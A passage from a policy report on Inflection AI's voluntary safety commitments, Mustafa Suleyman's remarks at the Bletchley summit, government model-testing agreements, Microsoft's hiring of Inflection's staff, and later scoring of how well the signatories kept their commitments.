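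Several discussions bore directly on Inflection's policy. Donelan's group, which discussed how developers should scale up responsibly, wanted companies to improve their safety policies within "months, not years" and regarded those policies as a baseline that could not replace government standards. The group on loss of control judged that existing models posed no existential risk but that nobody could rule one out for future models. It suggested that restrictions on some frontier development, or even a pause, might be suitable in the near term. Such a pause would work only if governments could stop less scrupulous developers from carrying on.

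Suleyman was sympathetic in principle to slowing down. In September he told Axios that he would "rather we act too early and slow down some innovation" than regulate too late. Inflection's policy, however, did not require the company to slow its own work.

### What Suleyman told journalists

Suleyman's remarks outside the sessions were more accessible. Chan and Lawless (2023), reporting for the Associated Press, included a photograph of him talking to a journalist on the first day. City A.M.'s *Entrepreneur says ‘focus on the big guys’ at AI safety summit* reported that he told a small group of reporters the summit was "a historic moment" and that he wanted regulators to begin with the largest companies. "Focus on the big guys," he said, because "we have all the resources, we're building the largest models".

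Suleyman's use of "we" at Bletchley placed Inflection, a company of about 40 people, among the giants. Earlier, when 80,000 Hours asked whether Inflection was speeding up the race, he had replied that others would build these models whatever it did. His description at Bletchley was more accurate by computing power, the measure he wanted auditors to check.

Suleyman was more even-handed about open release than he had been over the summer. He called it "a real conundrum" and offered no solution. He said it helps innovation, academic experiments and small start-ups, but also lets anyone have a huge impact on the world.

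He was also pleased that delegates were discussing "which capabilities are going to be regulated over the next five to 10 years". That was a slow timetable given how fast he expected models to grow. He may only have meant that regulation would take that long to complete, but Donelan's roundtable wanted to move faster.

Suleyman made his sharpest remark after the summit, about Elon Musk. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had closed the event by interviewing Musk on stage in London. Musk told him that AI would eventually leave nobody needing a job. Taylor (2023), in *Elon Musk says AI will create a future where ‘no job is needed’*, reported that Musk said people might instead receive a "universal high income". Musk also compared AI to a magic genie and warned that stories about genies tend to end badly.

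Suleyman replied on the BBC's *Question Time*. According to the account carried by Newsio, he said that Musk was "not an AI scientist", owned "a small AI company" and knew more about space and cars. He said this was why the world needed "an impartial, independent assessment of the trajectory of this technology", which was his case for the international panel. The attack on Musk's credentials was a weaker argument, since Suleyman was no scientist either and also ran a small AI company. But the quarrel did illustrate the problem, because both men were chief executives selling the technology they disagreed about.

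### The agreement on state-led testing

A smaller group of ten countries, the European Union and ten developers met on 2 November. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the developers as Inflection AI, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI. It does not name individuals, but Suleyman, as chief executive, very probably represented Inflection.

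China did not join this agreement. *At UK's AI Summit developers and govts agree on testing*, a Reuters story published in the Inquirer, reported that the Chinese were absent on the second day, but *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023) says that vice-minister Wu Zhaohui attended the closed meetings of government leaders, though nobody acknowledged his attendance at the time.

Under the agreement, developers would still devise and run their own safety tests, while governments would ensure that outsiders also tested frontier models, before and after release, for dangers to national security, public safety and society. Governments planned to build up their own expertise, work towards shared methods and pass results to other countries where a model would be used. Britain launched its AI Safety Institute as a first contribution, and wanted it ready in time for the models that companies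 would release in 2024.

The UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) gives a clearer account of what the companies agreed to do. They would support "appropriate independent evaluation and testing" of the next version of their models. Inflection had promised outside red-teaming in July, but under that commitment it could choose the testers. At Bletchley, it accepted in principle that a government body might do the testing.

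The participants left almost everything else open, including how long testers would have a model before its release, whether they could examine it without its safeguards, and whether the public would see the results. Nobody gained the power to stop a release. Governments would act "depending on their circumstances" and share findings where they could do so "safely, securely and appropriately", which let any of them do very little. Timing was also a problem, because Inflection announced Inflection-2 later that month, when the new institute had barely begun.

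Each government took responsibility for models developed within its own borders, a detail that mattered more later than it seemed to at the time. American officials would therefore have the first claim on nearly all the important models, including Inflection's. Countries where people only used the models kept their right to protect their citizens, but the agreement gave them no way to demand access.

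Suleyman had hoped that Bletchley would move some of the White House promises towards law. Multiple participants suggested that voluntary commitments would need a legal or regulatory footing "in due course", which the chair's summary lists among several more ambitious ideas for later summits in South Korea and France. Other ideas were presuming models dangerous until their makers proved them safe, testing them early in training and acting against AI interference in elections. Suleyman had publicly argued for some of these, but the summary does not attribute any of them to individuals.

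### Two verdicts

Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, attended the first day and came away supportive of the event. In the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, he argued that the people who built the internet had never held such a conversation, and that the world was still suffering cyberattacks as a result. He conceded that both agreements were thin on detail, and thought "conference" a better word than "summit". But he thought that the alternative was no meeting at all, and that Bletchley had created a group of officials and experts who would now meet regularly.

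Peta Masters of King's College London feared that the leading developers had an interest in mystifying their technology, overstating its abilities and hyping its dangers, so that they would stay "in the driver's seat" when governments made decisions.

Suleyman's remarks fit her description only in part. He stressed the dangers, and limits on open release would have hurt his competitors. But asking regulators to start with the biggest developers put the burden on companies like his own. Her concern applies better to the testing agreement, because governments could test only what companies let them see. Martin also warned that companies could capture their regulators, though he thought the British had handled that danger reasonably well. The two disagreed mainly over whether starting with voluntary measures would lead to anything firmer.

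### Testing since the summit

The testing happened, but slowly and on the companies' terms. The United States set up its own institute within NIST, the federal standards agency, and in August 2024 the institute announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The Trump administration later renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to MeriTalk, the center then renegotiated the agreements to suit the administration's priorities.

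On 5 May 2026 the centre added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the total to five developers, all parties to the Bletchley agreement. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports more than 40 completed evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often provided versions with reduced safeguards or none, so that testers could see the models' underlying capabilities. This settled one of the practical questions from 2023, at least for companies that chose to take part.

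Microsoft, where Suleyman worked by then, signed a similar agreement with Britain's institute, now called the AI Security Institute. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes joint research on dangerous capabilities and safeguards, and on how conversational AI behaves with users "in sensitive contexts". This last topic is close to what Inflection had promised to study for Pi, and a government institute is now helping to research it.

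Cooperation between the two governments has held up less well. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their newest models from the British testers until American officials had reviewed them, according to a Politico report summarised by Kelly (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. A senior official explained that "they're American companies". The requested delay is broadly consistent with the priority that the Bletchley text gave to a developer's home country, but it meant that Britain, which had organised the arrangement, could not count on seeing a model before its release.

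The American system has become less open as well. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September 2026 that the administration had finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models the month before but had not published it. By November the centre had changed its name again, had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research. In *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, two former officials said the administration had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics worried that politics could now shape the centre's findings, while others thought being closer to the president might bring it more money. Its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's.

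## What became of Inflection's promises and Suleyman's position, 2024 to 2026

On 19 March 2024, less than five months after the Bletchley summit, Microsoft announced that it had hired Suleyman, Inflection's chief executive, to run a new division, Microsoft AI, with Simonyan as its chief scientist. Almost all of Inflection's staff, then about 70 people, went with them.

Microsoft paid for a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's technology rather than buying the company. *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), a decision by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority, sets out the terms. Microsoft also paid Inflection and its shareholders to waive any claims over the hiring, extended the company's line of credit, and agreed to lend back some of the former staff temporarily as technical support. The regulator redacted the sums, but press reports put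 the licence at $650 million, which Inflection used to repay its investors.

Microsoft told the CMA that it had no interest in a second chatbot or in Pi's users. The regulator found that Pi had a very small share of British visits to chatbots and, unlike many competitors, had not kept or increased its audience.

Inflection kept Pi, its own name and its place among the White House signatories. Sean White took over as chief executive and turned the company towards business customers, whom it had barely begun to serve before the deal. Tech Brew's *Inflection’s CEO on how the startup has pivoted in the past year* (2025) describes the new strategy as more practical and less focused on pursuing superintelligence, though Suleyman had denied in 2023 that Inflection was building it.

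On 21 July 2026, three years to the day after the White House announcement, Inflection AI also returned to the consumer market, introducing Inflection AI Labs and a product called Pi Journeys. White said the company was building AI that "understands you, knows what matters to you" and brings people closer to those in their lives. The product is much the same as the one Matthew Gray objected to in 2023, though almost all of the company's staff have changed since then.

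### Who answers for a promise

The White House commitments bound companies, not their executives, so Inflection formally remained a signatory after losing nearly all the people who could have carried out its promises. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, but as Wang and colleagues point out, nobody undid the voluntary commitments.

The competition regulator decided that a team with the relevant know-how can count as a business, even if the buyer takes nothing else. In its view, the deal let Inflection's former staff continue developing their planned consumer products inside Microsoft, so it treated the hiring as a merger and then cleared it. A government could apply the same principle to safety commitments, so that whoever takes over a development team also takes over its safety promises. The White House text had no such provision. Microsoft was willing to pay Inflection's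 shareholders to give up their legal claims, but the public had no legal claims because the promises were voluntary.

The Inflection staff who went to Microsoft moved from one signatory to another, since Microsoft had signed the same White House commitments on the same day and had joined the same testing agreement at Bletchley. The promises that Inflection had made only in its own safety policy, including the safety team's power to stop a launch and the research on AI companions, did not carry over to Microsoft.

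The date of the move also helps divide the responsibility. Suleyman was still in charge when Inflection's first deadline passed at the end of 2023. White and the board are responsible for anything that fell due, or that the company signed, after March 2024.

### The Seoul commitments

On 21 May 2024, two months after the move, Inflection and 15 other companies made further safety promises by agreeing to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit, the successor to Bletchley. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework explaining how it measured severe risks and at what point it would consider them intolerable. According to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), the companies also promised "not [to] develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

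This was what Inflection's 2023 policy had lacked, and it covered development as well as launches. The frameworks were due before the next summit, in France in early 2025. Reid Hoffman, speaking for Inflection, said the company looked forward to discussing "our safety framework" there.

Inflection missed the deadline for publishing a safety framework. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, still included Inflection among those without one in December 2025. Ten of the original 16 had published frameworks by then, including Microsoft. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The other four were Inflection, Mistral, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. Inflection may have published a framework in 2026, at least ten months late.

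Publishing a framework was not enough to keep the promise either. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, judged that ten of the 16 had not publicly met every part of the Seoul commitment. *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*, the group's announcement in the Journal of Cyber Policy, lists Meta and xAI among the ten and describes risk thresholds across the industry as vague. The group gave its highest grade, a B-, to Anthropic.

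Inflection had already lost its staff when it signed, so its managers knew what kind of company they were committing. This weakens the argument that it no longer needed a framework because it had stopped competing at the frontier, which would otherwise be a reasonable excuse for a company that sells customised chatbots to businesses.

### Inflection's score

Wang and colleagues published the most thorough check on the White House commitments in August 2025, scoring all 16 signatories. They marked each company on 30 yes-or-no indicators, with wording taken from the commitments. They used only what the companies had published about themselves up to 31 December 2024, and ignored leaks and press reports. Two of the researchers independently scored every company and agreed on 363 of the 480 marks, or about 76%, and the whole team then settled the rest. The results therefore involve a fair amount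 of judgment, which the researchers attribute partly to the vague wording of the commitments.

Inflection scored 36.7%. The average was 53.3% for all 16 companies and 69.0% for the seven, including Inflection, that signed first, in July 2023. The other six all scored at least 66.7%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, and only Apple, at 13.3%, scored lower than Inflection.

The appendix gives the reasons for each mark:

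| Commitment | Inflection's points | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 0 of 3 | Too little detail on who tested the models and for which dangers |
| Information sharing | 1 of 4 | Belonged to a US government consortium; no evidence of sharing private information |
| Model-weight security | 0 of 3 | Restricted access to data and code, but did not mention weights |
| Outside reports of flaws | 1 of 2 | Ran a closed bug bounty pilot |
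| Watermarking | 4 of 4 | Default points, because its models made no audio or images |
| Public reporting | 3 of 7 | Described capabilities, limitations and banned uses, but no safety evaluations or adversarial tests |
| Research on societal risks | 2 of 4 | Gave its safety team real powers; worked with Thorn, a child-protection charity |
| Society's great challenges | 0 of 3 | No relevant evidence |

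The total is 11 points out of 30. The four points for watermarking are weak evidence of Inflection's conduct, because companies received them by default if they didn't make the kind of content the commitment covered. Pi did speak aloud, but the commitment exempted the default voices of AI assistants. Without those four indicators, Inflection's score is 7 out of 26, or 27%. Anthropic also received the four points by default, but its score falls only from 80% to 77% without them.

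A zero means that the researchers did not find enough public evidence. It does not prove that a company broke its word, and for most of the commitments no company had promised to publish evidence. Security is the clearest case, because a company may have good reasons not to disclose how it protects its weights. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on security. Inflection had written that it limited access to its data and code, and it probably protected its weights the same way, but the researchers gave credit only for measures specific to weights.

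The yes-or-no marks also give no credit for partial efforts. Inflection's safety policy described work with mental health professionals and a biosecurity project, but Inflection got no points for red-teaming, the same as a company that had published nothing. This is still its most awkward result, because it was the only one of the first seven companies to score zero on red-teaming, the commitment it had put first in its own statement and promised to apply to "everything".

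Part of the gap is explained by membership in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body through which members share safety information. The other six original signatories all belonged, which was enough to earn them two of the four points for information sharing. Inflection never joined, although Suleyman had emphasized sharing red-team findings with competitors.

Of the companies scored, including Microsoft, only Inflection and Google got the point for empowering their trust and safety teams. Inflection got it because its team could block malicious users and put safeguards in place. But the evidence was a policy from October 2023, and Microsoft hired almost everyone at Inflection five months later. The model being scored, Inflection 3.0, came out under White. Five of Inflection's seven points outside watermarking rest at least partly on documents from 2023, before Microsoft's hiring, so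 the score may be higher than Inflection deserved at the end of 2024.

### The promises with dates

The promises in the safety policy were easier to check than those in the White House text. Inflection AI had yet to deliver the wider bug bounty, technical safety paper, research on AI companions and safety documents for each new model that it had promised.

The record on all four is poor. Wang and colleagues looked for evidence up to the end of 2024 and credited Inflection only with the closed bounty pilot it had already described in October 2023. They found no published safety evaluations, adversarial testing results, discussion of societal risks or safety research by the company. A technical safety paper or a study of how companions affect their users would have supplied at least some of this. For Inflection 3.0, the company published examples of the model's capabilities and a list of limitations,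 which falls well short of safety documentation.

Inflection may have published some of this and later taken it down. The researchers note that companies often remove documents or bury them deep in their websites. But a company is unlikely to hide a paper it had announced twice, and the simplest explanation is that the people who were supposed to write it left.

That explanation does not cover the bug bounty, which was due while Suleyman was still in charge, and it does not fully excuse the delay in the companion research. In July 2026 Inflection published findings about AI companions, based on asking people what they wanted from AI. Some wanted a coach or mentor, while others wanted a chef to suggest recipes or a DJ to choose their music. This is market research and does not answer the question Inflection had set itself in 2023 about how such companions affect their users.

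For the first anniversary of the commitments, in July 2024, MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signatories what they had done to keep them. According to Wang and colleagues, all but Inflection replied. The company had been rebuilding for only four months and may have had nobody who knew the answers, although it had found someone to speak for it in Seoul in May.

Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making such commitments on what they have done about each one. Inflection's report would have been due in January 2024, when Suleyman and the staff who had made the promises were still at the company and could have written it.

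### Did the July text cover any of Inflection's models?

Any failure by Inflection to meet the commitments was a breach only if they applied to its models. The July scope clause limited the most concrete commitments to models beyond the existing frontier, and by the company's own account neither Inflection-1 nor Inflection-2 exceeded it.

Inflection released Inflection-2.5 in March 2024, less than two weeks before Suleyman left, and described it as close to GPT-4 but not better. The CMA similarly judged Pi's general intelligence and accuracy at the time of the deal "broadly comparable" to those of many competitors. If the clause referred to the frontier at the time of each release rather than in July 2023, Inflection-2.5 was further below that frontier, because competitors had released better models in the meantime.

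So on a strict reading of the July text, the promises to red-team new models and report on them covered none of the three models. Oddly, although Inflection was invited to the White House because of what it was going to build, it never built a model to which those promises applied while Suleyman ran it, so it could not have broken them in that time.

The September wording, if it applied to the first seven signatories at all, leads to the opposite answer, because Inflection-2 and Inflection-2.5 each improved on the company's previous best model. Wang and colleagues relied partly on this wording in deciding to score each company's leading model.

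Inflection's own words are a better standard than either version. It had said it would red-team everything and publish a paper on safety, with no exception for weaker models. By that standard, it fell short on the paper, and it published too little for outsiders to judge the red-teaming.

### Suleyman at Microsoft

Suleyman is still chief executive of Microsoft AI, where he leads the development of the company's own models. On 14 September 2026 he published a code of conduct for that work. It sets out a chain of command and a list of constraints intended to keep the models under human control. He had announced in 2025 that he was working towards superintelligence, which made such rules more necessary than they had been at Inflection.

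In an interview with Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft AI chief*, Suleyman said it was time for the leading laboratories to coordinate on safety, by which he meant "disclosing how capable your models are to responsible third parties". An Anthropic researcher had recently resigned, warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives, and Dario Amodei had proposed ways to slow development.

The proposal is close to the "Scale & Capabilities Audits" Suleyman had called for on Twitter in 2023. Amodei had offered to give independent evaluators permanent, employee-level access inside Anthropic. Suleyman replied that laboratories had discussed this idea for years and listed the obstacles, starting with the choice of a neutral third party. He had been unsure in 2023 who should do the auditing, and three years later he still did not have an answer. In the meantime, Microsoft had agreed to let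 the American and British government institutes test its models. Government testing is one way to settle who does the auditing, but Suleyman had wanted something that covered every leading developer.

His tone on extreme risks had changed more than his proposals. In 2023 he had put a "nontrivial percentage" on some kind of existential threat within a decade. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, had estimated a more than 10% chance that AI would wipe out humanity, and Suleyman now dismissed that estimate as "not really a helpful frame". His two statements do not strictly conflict, because he objected to the framing and gave no lower number. He also told Herrera that the industry did not sufficiently agree that technology should serve humanity, and that nobody should create something they could not control.

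The bigger change was that he mostly addressed other companies in this interview. In 2023 he had wanted laws, licences and a condition on chip sales, all of which needed governments to act. This may be partly because his main audience in Washington had become less receptive. President Trump had just called the doomsday scenarios exaggerated. Suleyman would not say whether Microsoft would join a safety pact that Sam Altman had hinted at a few days earlier.

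### The accord of September 2026

Two weeks later, on 29 September, six companies signed a new set of voluntary commitments at the White House: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which owns xAI. Of the seven companies from July 2023, Amazon, Microsoft and Inflection did not sign.

The 2023 commitments mostly listed things for companies to do, such as testing for particular dangers, while the accord deals more with who checks that they do them. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists internal controls, audits and board oversight. The audits are both internal and external, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026). The 2023 text did not require outside audits, which is the main reason Wang and colleagues had to rely on what the companies chose to publish.

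Kanchwala (2026) reports in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* that the accord creates no legally binding rules. A company that skipped its audits would therefore risk little beyond its reputation, as under the 2023 commitments. Open Magazine reported that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force. Biden's officials had also presented their commitments as a step towards regulation.

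Suleyman does not seem to have commented publicly on the accord, which came two weeks after he had said the time for coordination was now. It contains much of what he had been asking for, including outside scrutiny of the leading developers. Neither Inflection nor Microsoft has signed it. Microsoft's absence is hard to explain by its size or ambitions, and the accord's controls and audits therefore do not cover the models Suleyman is building.
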